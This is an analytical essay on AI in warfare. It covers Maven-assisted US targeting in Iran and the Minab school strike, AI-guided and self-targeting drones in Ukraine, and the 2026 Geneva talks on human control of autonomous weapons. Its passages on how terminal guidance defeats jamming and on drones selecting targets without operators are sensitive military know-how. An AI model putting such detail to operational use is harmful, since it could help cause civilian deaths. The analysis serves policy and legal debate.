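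The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying a map. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose, but it could have risen for other reasons, so the finding is better evidence against the claim that AI makes strikes safer than it is evidence that AI makes them deadlier.

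Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. More time than that was available to review each target, because many officers worked at once and had prepared many of the targets long before. Even without preparation, twenty teams sharing the work could have spent almost 29 minutes on each target.

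The number of people also matters. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If both groups handled the same number of targets, there were a hundredth as many people per target. This does no harm if the other 1,980 people were copying coordinates between computers, but it is dangerous if some of them would have noticed a playground at the target.

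Speed has clear benefits elsewhere, such as when a pilot flying towards an air-defence missile needs an immediate warning. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that AI cut the time needed to send aircrews intelligence about threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The school at Minab

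On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. The New York Times found that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite pictures showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target.

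At first, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site had probably come from a list that analysts had compiled over decades. He added that AI might have prevented the attack, since software can compare old and new satellite pictures and a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

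Later reports gave the software a larger role. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and overreliance on AI, according to a Chinese television summary carried by 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). American analysts had noticed the building's new use as early as 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

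*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven had recommended the school for attack and no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the school. These specialists help commanders check that targets are military and draw up "no strike" lists. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut their teams by 90 per cent. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

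The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, so most of this depends on anonymous sources. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person approved a record that described a school as a military site. Like the captain of the Vincennes, they had the authority to fire but did not know what they were shooting at.

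The speed of combat did not require this. The building had been there for years, and planners could have looked at a recent picture of it weeks before the war without warning Iran or delaying a missile.

How much the pace of the bombing achieved is also doubtful. Cooper said the United States met its military objectives in under forty days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) found that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

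### Anthony King and the organisation behind the software

The sociologist Anthony King argues that decision support is the most important change AI has brought to war. For his 2025 book *AI, Automation, and War*, he interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli armed forces and technology industries. *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, Jacobin's review of the book, summarises his case. King thinks that both the hope and the fear of full autonomy are misplaced, because armed forces mainly use AI to understand a situation, plan operations, find targets and conduct cyber operations. He also rejects the popular idea of "human-machine teaming" because it treats software as an equal colleague. Armies now depend on technology companies for these tools, which is changing relations between soldiers and civilians. King complains that much writing on the subject has "fetishized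 AI as a technology" and ignored how people organise themselves around it.

Minab fits this argument well. The reported causes include an unconnected database, a team that hardly existed any more, and staff who expected a check that the supplier says was not its job. Either a better algorithm or a phone call between two offices might have caught the mistake.

King's evidence is weaker as a forecast. Insiders have reasons to say people remain in charge, and he interviewed them before the war on Iran. Albergotti reports that Palantir expects language models to do more, possibly including autonomous targeting decisions. His sources thought in March that the models could not yet do this, but AI has improved quickly since then.

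The difference between decision support and autonomy can also become very small. If reviewers reject one proposal in a hundred, 99 attacks go ahead, compared with 100 without review. Automation bias and quotas both make reviewers more likely to approve proposals. King may be right that armies will keep people in the process, but those people may still prevent few attacks.

### Should the standard cover these tools?

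Article 36's original 2013 proposal would have covered AI systems that suggest targets, because it required people to know why each target was suggested as well as to approve the attack. The officers Abraham interviewed approved attacks without knowing why the targets had been suggested. Later definitions leave these systems out because they are based on the weapon, and a guided bomb aimed at coordinates is not autonomous, however the coordinates were chosen.

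It would be difficult to extend the standard to a category of software, because maps, spreadsheets and databases all support targeting. An army could also escape the standard by calling its system a database, which is what Israel called Lavender. It would be more practical to apply the standard whenever someone approves a target, whatever software produced the target.

The duty would have to require good information as well as a person's presence. The school at Minab would have met Amoroso and Tamburrini's condition for approving a target that software selects, because planners had listed it long before. A stricter rule could set a maximum age for pictures of fixed targets and require someone to look for signs of civilian use. Troops under fire would need an exception, which commanders would be tempted to apply too broadly.

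Others reply that the law of war already covers such tools, since an attacker has the same duties whether the target came from an analyst or a computer. Just Security examined the Minab strike under ordinary targeting law, and the UN mission needed no special rule about AI to find reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

They are right about individual strikes. The law is much less specific about how an organisation must prepare them. It requires feasible precautions, and a reviewer given five minutes per target can claim that a longer check wasn't feasible. The ICRC rejects a similar excuse from an attacker who chose a weapon too fast to stop, and its reasoning should also apply to a commander who chose a target list too long to check. But the law sets no minimum number of reviewers and no maximum age for a photograph. In 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to reduce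 civilian casualties, but Hegseth was still able to cut most of the staff who did that work. Lawfare blames such choices rather than AI, and argues that private companies should not be expected to guard against military misuse.

Either approach needs evidence of what reviewers did. Maven could help provide it, because commanders can take a target from identification to attack inside that one program. It could record when an officer opened a file, how old the pictures were and when the officer approved the strike. Investigators could then check a claim of 20-second approvals against the records, without relying on six anonymous officers.

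## Drones in Ukraine: does the battlefield force autonomy?

Along the front in Ukraine, enemy jamming often cuts a pilot's radio link to a drone seconds before the drone reaches its target. Both armies now have drones with software that can finish the attack without the pilot. This is the best case for the view that technology dictates how wars are fought, because an army that fails to respond to jamming wastes drones and loses soldiers. A pilot who has lost the video feed also has no way to recheck the target, whereas the planners who chose targets in Iran could have looked at a newer photograph.

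### How a drone loses its pilot

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small craft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. Kateryna Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes interfere with Ukrainian drones too, and a hill or a building can block the signal.

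Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from a lorry. It needs another 15 seconds to get there. If the drone holds its course, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second will have travelled 150 metres by then.

Terminal guidance hands this last part of the flight to software. Bondar describes how it works on the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies towards the enemy while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If interference rises, the pilot can switch on a cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then looks for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. From that moment the drone steers itself towards the target, even one moving at 80 kilometres an hour. If the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

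Target search goes further, because the software itself selects a vehicle or person that fits a target profile. Only a drone that does this is an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, but Bondar found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for any uncrewed craft with some automatic functions. Other software only marks possible targets on the screen and leaves the pilot to choose. A Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda (2026) that the AI can spot a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the pilot may not see it.

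### How much the software helps

Bondar's interviewees said that about 10 to 20 per cent of attacks succeeded when a pilot had to steer all the way, and about 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures.

These figures are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, and no controlled trial supports them. In 2024 Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones but began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, so the crews that got them may have been unusually good or may have saved them for easier targets. A drone also counts as a "hit" if it lands within a reasonable distance of its target, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Bondar reports that highly skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of attacks, so the software would roughly double their success rate rather than quadruple it.

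Other reports on AI guidance are mixed. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 per cent, though these were preliminary results for his own product. Bohdan, a front-line pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting, told the news site Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground.

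An army has good reason to buy the software even if the claims made for it are far too generous. If an FPV drone costs $500 and hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit takes 6.7 drones on average and costs about $3,330. If a module that adds $70 per drone, roughly what The Fourth Law charges, raised the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit would take 1.3 drones and cost $760. The module would pay for itself even if the hit rate rose only to just over 17 per cent. Few commanders would refuse it at that price, and soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less.

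In March 2025 Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, up from 0.5 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) put this at about a million drones. It is unclear whether Ukraine bought that many. The Kyiv Independent later described terminal guidance as fairly standard on FPV drones, while Hunder wrote in June 2026 (*Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*) that pilots still flew most drones. Both can be true, because a pilot flies a drone with terminal guidance until it locks onto a target.

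### Who lets drones choose their own targets?

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that machine learning is easier to fit into a drone when the task is specific and predictable. Following one chosen object is such a task, but finding a target among fields, wrecks and decoys is much harder. One officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see.

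The main claim that Ukrainian drones have selected and killed people comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) gives his account of a test about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found, without sending back video. Crews later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Kokhanovskyy said it was a single test and his side never used the method more widely.

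The defence ministry did not comment. In August, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* called his statements the only evidence that such drones had killed soldiers. If his account is right, ten drones hit about three targets, well below the success rate Bondar's interviewees gave for terminal guidance. This was only one test, but it gives no sign that removing the pilot made the drones more effective.

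Newer Ukrainian drones are harder to classify. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade use Bumblebee drones from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The AI picks out a target and locks on, and the drone can work with or without a pilot. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary in Singapore's Straits Times, claimed that Hornet drones had struck Russian supply routes "without human intervention". But RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, described the Hornet as homing in on its targets semi-autonomously, which could mean only terminal guidance.

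Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that Russian operators still had to determine the target, though drones were increasingly able to pursue it. Later evidence suggests that some Russian drones choose targets themselves. On 6 July a Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and LB.ua reports that analysis of the wreckage showed it had selected its own target. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a small computer that costs about $100.

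She also reports that the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December had an autonomous guidance system. Russia sent 35 jet-powered drones in that daytime attack, which killed ten people according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said that jamming could neither bring the drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Resistance to jamming does not show that the drones chose their targets, because a drone can also navigate to a fixed target by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

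By early December 2026, there was good evidence that both armies used terminal guidance. The evidence for target search consisted of one developer's account of a Ukrainian test and analysis of Russian weapons, mostly by people in Ukraine. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* reported in October that both sides used drones that find, follow and destroy targets, but Ukrainian soldiers said that people still decided whether to attack.

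### Keeping the pilot connected

An army can also respond to jamming with fibre-optic drones, which unroll a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers have no effect because there is no radio link, so the pilot can watch until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment. Carrying the spool leaves less weight for explosives and batteries, and the cable limits the range and can snag or break. Russia nevertheless built these drones in large numbers, and Bohdan expected them to become more common. So the competition that spread terminal guidance also spread a drone that gives its pilot more control.

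Better radios can switch frequencies faster than a jammer can follow. The American company Skydio's X2 drones failed in Ukraine in 2022 because they used fixed frequencies. Skydio sent teams there more than 30 times and designed a successor that resists jamming. Shield AI, another American company, used frequency hopping and stronger links on its V-BAT reconnaissance drone. But an expensive radio makes less sense on an FPV drone, which flies only once, than on a V-BAT, which costs about a million dollars and returns to base.

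A relay drone can pass the signal over a hill or around a building, but it is one more aircraft to supply and possibly lose, and Bondar notes that relays are not always available or reliable. The VGI-9's cruise control is cheaper. Like a relay, it leaves the choice of target to the pilot, but only if the signal returns once the drone has passed the jammed strip.

Terminal guidance can give the pilot more time to decide. Bondar reports that software could once recognise targets only from about 300 metres, and now averages about a kilometre in combat. If a jammer at the target had a range of 300 metres, a drone that recognised the target from that distance would lose contact with its pilot at the same moment. A drone that recognised it from a kilometre away, flying at 20 metres a second, would have 700 metres, or 35 seconds, before the jamming began. The pilot could use that time to check the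 target and, if necessary, cancel the lock.

This works only if the pilot can identify the target from outside the jammer's range. If jamming covers the whole area, the pilot may never see the target. The crew must then use a cable, choose another weapon, give up the attack or let the drone search for the target on its own. The determinist argument is much stronger here, especially for moving targets beyond the reach of a cable.

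### What Ukraine has allowed

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media. A strict reading of this rule might forbid terminal guidance, since nobody can verify the target once the link has failed. The ministry presumably counts the pilot's decision to lock on as verification. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and UNITED24 Media wrote in August 2026 that the country still had no official framework for using such weapons.

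The officials responsible disagree about how long a person should stay involved in decisions. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that AI was a matter of survival but that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Two months later he told Hunder that AI might eventually become faster than people, and that human involvement would then slow decisions down. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that he wanted a human to make the final decision. Other officials have said the government is discussing looser rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

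Manufacturers also disagree. Kokhanovskyy said he "would love to operate without that restriction". DevDroid, which makes remotely controlled machine guns that track people with AI, left out automatic fire because it feared the guns would hit Ukrainian troops. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, which makes drone guidance systems, said his company was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed out that even Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without producing something people could fully trust.

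Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and that the army kept human confirmation more for safety than for ethics. The risk of friendly fire seems to give commanders a selfish reason to keep control, which is likely to last longer in wartime than a promise to diplomats. But that reason would disappear if software could tell the two armies apart, or if a commander knew that no Ukrainian troops were nearby.

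Ukraine's long-range drones show most clearly that people can still choose the target when a drone loses its link to the operator. The drones cross a 60-kilometre strip of jamming at the border and may fly more than 1,000 kilometres into Russia, with software navigating for much of the way. Analysts choose the refinery or airfield beforehand, and one operator described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let these drones choose their own targets, because they spend too long flying over Russian cities.

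### Control after the link is gone

A pilot using terminal guidance meets most of the requirements of meaningful human control. The pilot picks one vehicle, sees what is around it and starts the attack, which is level 1 on the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, the pilot cannot see the target for 15 seconds, during which soldiers might surrender or a civilian car might pull up beside them. Artillery shells have the same defect, which armies have always accepted.

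A less obvious danger is that the drone follows the wrong object. Older software tracked a patch of pixels and could lose it in a shadow. Azhnyuk says that his modules recognise the target itself as it passes through shadows or trees. This makes the drone more accurate, but if a lorry disappears into a wood and a similar lorry comes out, the software may follow the second one. If it can also search for any other lorry, it has begun to select targets. Engineers could make the drone break off when it loses sight of its target for more than, say, two seconds. A setting like this may determine whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon.

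A longer delay also makes the pilot's choice less reliable. In a training exercise that the Kyiv Independent watched, a V-BAT photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap strike drone, which had to find the same car. Rain blurred the strike drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it arrived. People had chosen that car, but in a war its passengers could have changed by then.

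With target search, control depends on the limits on area, time and type of target. The 2024 test was limited to a short flight in a designated area close to the front, but had almost no limit on the type of target. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed", which would include a wounded or surrendering soldier. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian was still an unsolved problem. A commander might responsibly send such a drone against tanks on a stretch of road with no friendly vehicles nearby. To send it against people responsibly, the commander would have to know that everyone in the area was an enemy who would still be fighting when it arrived.

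If the drone did choose its own target, the Zaporizhzhia strike fails this test even more clearly, because most people at a petrol station in a city are civilians. Restricting the software to vehicles would not help there. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance system, can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, so a crew could set it to ignore civilian vehicles. But soldiers also travel in civilian cars, and a crew that wanted to attack them could set it to target those cars instead.

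Investigators would also find it hard to learn what happened. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video. Even Kokhanovskyy's side had to send other drones to find out what the ten quadcopters had hit.

### How much does jamming explain?

Jamming largely explains why both armies adopted terminal guidance. The module is cheap and pays for itself even if it helps only slightly. Different ministers or manufacturers might have delayed its adoption by some months, but it is hard to imagine a long war in which neither side used it. The committees and personalities that MacKenzie describes matter much less here than they did for nuclear missiles, because crews find out within days whether a drone works.

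The demand for target search has other causes. Russia can draw on about three times as many people as Ukraine, which wants to replace soldiers with machines wherever it can. If drones could find their own targets, one operator could run several attacks at once, from further away and in less danger from the Russian units that hunt drone pilots. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100". A shortage of soldiers is as serious a problem for an army as jamming, but commanders can weigh it against the risk of killing their own troops or civilians.

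Ukraine's restraint is weaker evidence against determinism than it looks. Bondar found that full autonomy was absent in 2025 mainly because the technology was not good enough, and an army gives up little by forbidding something that does not work yet. The rule will only really be tested when drones can search better than pilots, and AI is improving quickly. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may then drop the human decision from practical necessity, before anyone changes the rules. Every report of a Russian drone that picks its own targets adds to the pressure to do so, as in the race between two countries described earlier.

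Even then, Ukraine would have more than two options. It could let drones search for incoming drones, which carry nobody, while requiring a pilot to choose any target on the ground. It could allow searches for tanks in a small area and forbid searches for people. It could also spend more on fibre-optic drones. Each option would mean giving up some attacks, and a government fighting for survival might reject them all, but jamming would not determine its choice.

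The headline of LB.ua's October interview quotes Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, as saying "It is already impossible to stop the development." He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may well be right. The army still decides which targets its drones may search for, and where.

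## The Geneva talks: how a standard of human control was drafted and weakened

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of human control that every participating government could accept, but only after deleting many of the details. In the last days of the talks, the United States and Russia insisted on changes that removed several safeguards, including requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable. Two months later, Russian objections stopped the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) from starting negotiations on a binding treaty.

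### From principles to a draft

The Group of Governmental Experts works by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. In 2019 the Group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, and that armies should use these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Governments did not agree that anyone must have meaningful control over individual attacks. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Group added that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of an operation and train operators adequately.

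Later that year, CCW members told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same text as governments that wanted only voluntary guidance. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, combined their proposals into the rolling text, which delegations revised over three years. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports.

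The Group also needs consensus on procedure, so campaigners could attend its final session partly because Russia agreed. When the session opened on 31 August 2026, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the condition that non-governmental organisations did not "politicise" the work or accuse any state. If they did, Russia would consider its agreement void, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that the UN publishes as an unofficial record.

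### What the December 2025 text required

The 18 December version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) contained the Group's most detailed published clauses on control up to then. Its main clause stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The text said that states "should" ensure this through several measures, but it used firmer language for its prohibitions, such as the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

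Under the first measure, armies would operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command and show "due regard for ethical considerations". A human would assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, but the clause did not specify when. The commander in the earlier loitering munition example could make this assessment before launch, for every vehicle the munition might attack in the next two hours. Human Rights Watch (2025) had objected to this during the chair's consultations, arguing that a person has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of a specific attack, because the situation changes quickly.

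The next measure was to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, but the text gave no figures. A commander who restricted the munition to armoured vehicles, two hours, 40 square kilometres and one strike would have limited all four, although the earlier calculation gave an average of 0.4 wrongful engagements for a search of that size. The limit on engagements was still valuable because it would contain an error shared by many munitions. If a group of munitions with a limit of three strikes all mistook tractors for tanks, the group would stop after three strikes.

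States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Suppose the munition's software added lorries to its target profile after detecting that they often travel with tanks. That would be a significant change, so a person would have to approve it. Choosing a different route around a hill probably wouldn't count as significant. The word "significantly" left armies to decide the cases in between.

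Finally, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link could comply if its warhead disarmed itself after two hours, although nobody could stop it before then. Human Rights Watch pointed out that even a working off switch helps only if the operator has enough time to use it.

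Other clauses dealt with problems that had caused earlier disasters. Under these clauses, states should test the weapons in realistic simulations, give operators displays they can understand, and reduce automation bias as much as possible. An army that followed this advice would have avoided some of the mistakes behind the Patriot accidents of 2003, but the advice included no standard for judging whether an army had done enough.

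### What "context-appropriate" conceded

American policy lets the required control depend on the context, with good reason. The control appropriate for a planned strike on a building would leave a ship too little time to defend itself against incoming missiles, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be useless in a town.

The phrase set no minimum level of control for any context, so each army would judge for itself how much was needed. Human Rights Watch wanted a stricter standard in places where civilians live. Negotiators could have written that into the text, for example by requiring an operator to choose each target in a populated area, but the December version didn't specify where control had to be stricter.

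The United States also objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", calling it a new term that humanitarian law does not require, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. American diplomats argued that governments interpret such phrases differently, and that joining judgment and control "in a single package" would make this worse. They wanted the Group to describe in detail the existing legal rules and specific measures for following them.

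The objection to vagueness is sound. A list of specific measures would be more useful to a commander than a phrase, as long as governments don't take the measures off it.

### The last two days

In early July the chair circulated a draft report based on a revised version of the rolling text. It was stricter than the December version in one respect. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it added four requirements, that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. These terms mean that people should be able to foresee what a weapon will do and count on it to do that consistently, and that investigators should be able to reconstruct what happened afterwards and understand why the weapon selected its target.

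The July draft was also weaker because it no longer restricted these weapons to "military objects", as the December text had. The ICRC understood this term to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and wanted to restore the restriction.

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated another version. He had deleted a paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, leaving the matter for possible future negotiations. In a United Nations transcript, he explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might have suggested that existing duties were optional. The draft kept the requirements for predictability and the related qualities, and added explanation for delegations that did not consider them agreed legal terms.

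Several governments said they could accept this version but not a weaker one. Switzerland called it the "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil said further dilution would be "untenable". The next day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries might prevent any agreement.

The Washington Post later described the final day of the talks, using documents and three people familiar with them. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarises the Post's account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, American and Russian diplomats rewrote large parts of the text. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with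 the changes.

The chair suspended the formal meeting that evening and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegations adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September.

Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, but governments confirmed part of it in public. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting the following week, at which Austria complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Austria did not name the delegations, but Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States.

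### What the report lost

The table compares the drafts with the adopted report on the points where the difference is clearest.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (December) | "Control and human judgment" |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations (December) | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons as well as using them (December) | No reference |
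| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required (July) | No reference |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention (December) | Missing, according to France |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States must refrain (December) | No such paragraph |

The references to design and development mattered because an army cannot later add some kinds of control, such as a record of what a munition's camera saw. Deleting the references makes the report less useful to an official who wants to reject a bad design before the army has paid for it, though existing law still requires many states to review new weapons.

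Traceability and explainability would have helped most after something had gone wrong. Without them, an army can investigate a strike and honestly report that it could not find out why the weapon selected that target. The delegations that objected to these words had a reasonable question about how predictable or explainable a weapon must be, but governments could have answered it in later negotiations, as they would have to for "control", which stayed in the report. Dropping the words also fits poorly with the United States' argument in 2025, when it asked for specific measures in place of an ambiguous phrase.

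Tan cites the Washington Post's observation that several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Trump administration had ordered officials to rewrite. The American position in Geneva therefore seems to have changed before the published policy did.

The limit on a weapon changing its own mission probably disappeared in the final hours. On the evening of 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters. A week later, France listed the limit among the elements missing from the report that needed more discussion.

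The Washington Post also reported that the two countries had removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The December text had no requirement that strict. Its nearest equivalent was the human assessment of legal obligations, which a commander could complete before launch. If a later draft did require someone to review every target before a strike, it would have come close to banning autonomous weapons. If the newspaper was instead paraphrasing the legal assessment, the deletion was smaller but still removed a person's duty to consider what the weapon might hit.

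Human Rights Watch also criticised the report for referring only to international humanitarian law, when earlier drafts had referred to international law in general. In den Bosch described its scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Either way, the report offers little guidance on policing, where human rights law normally allows officers to use lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC had warned that police and other security forces might adopt autonomous weapons that armies had developed for use against people.

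### Control by whom?

In its comments on the chair's August suggestions, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but they attached it only to "judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because, according to a United Nations transcript, the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later described the control as exercised "directly or indirectly".

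The word order therefore matters less than the word "indirectly". An operator who picks a vehicle on a screen controls the munition directly. Someone who approved the munition's software a year earlier, or set its search area that morning, might claim to control it indirectly. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude such claims.

Türkiye put its interpretation on record before the report was adopted, as another United Nations transcript shows. It said the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" or require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also read every "must" in the text as restating duties that a state already has. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons, so it did not want the report to impose that duty indirectly.

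This reading is plausible, since the report is not a treaty and cannot bind anyone. But the report describes control and human judgment as necessary for complying with the law. If that only restates existing law, an army that attacks without them is already breaking the law, a consequence Türkiye may not have wanted. Governments can still argue about how much control is necessary, but one that accepted the report would find it hard to argue that none is.

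### Which weapons the report covers

After years of trying, the Group also agreed on a description of the weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the adopted wording, which covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system, in a way that results in loss of life.

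Before the adoption, in den Bosch recorded two understandings of this paragraph. The first was that a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. A drone that can find and kill people by itself fits the description even if its manufacturer calls it a reconnaissance aircraft. This also helps classify drones that can switch between human approval and autonomous attack, because the current software setting does not change what the drone can do.

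His other understanding concerned an exception for attacks on a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that the people responsible for the attack have chosen. He explained that such a group is a particular formation they have identified. A category such as "armoured vehicles", from which the weapon selects its own target, does not qualify. The exception covers a commander who sees six tanks on a road and sends a munition to hit one of them, but not a commander who sends it to hit any tank in the district. It should also cover the locked-on drones in Ukraine, because a pilot has chosen the vehicle.

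One delegation opposed adding a test about the moment of engagement. According to a United Nations transcript, it argued that the essential question is who chooses the target, because that person has already made the critical judgement. This argument works for a locked-on drone seconds from its target, but less well when the strike comes twenty minutes after the target is chosen.

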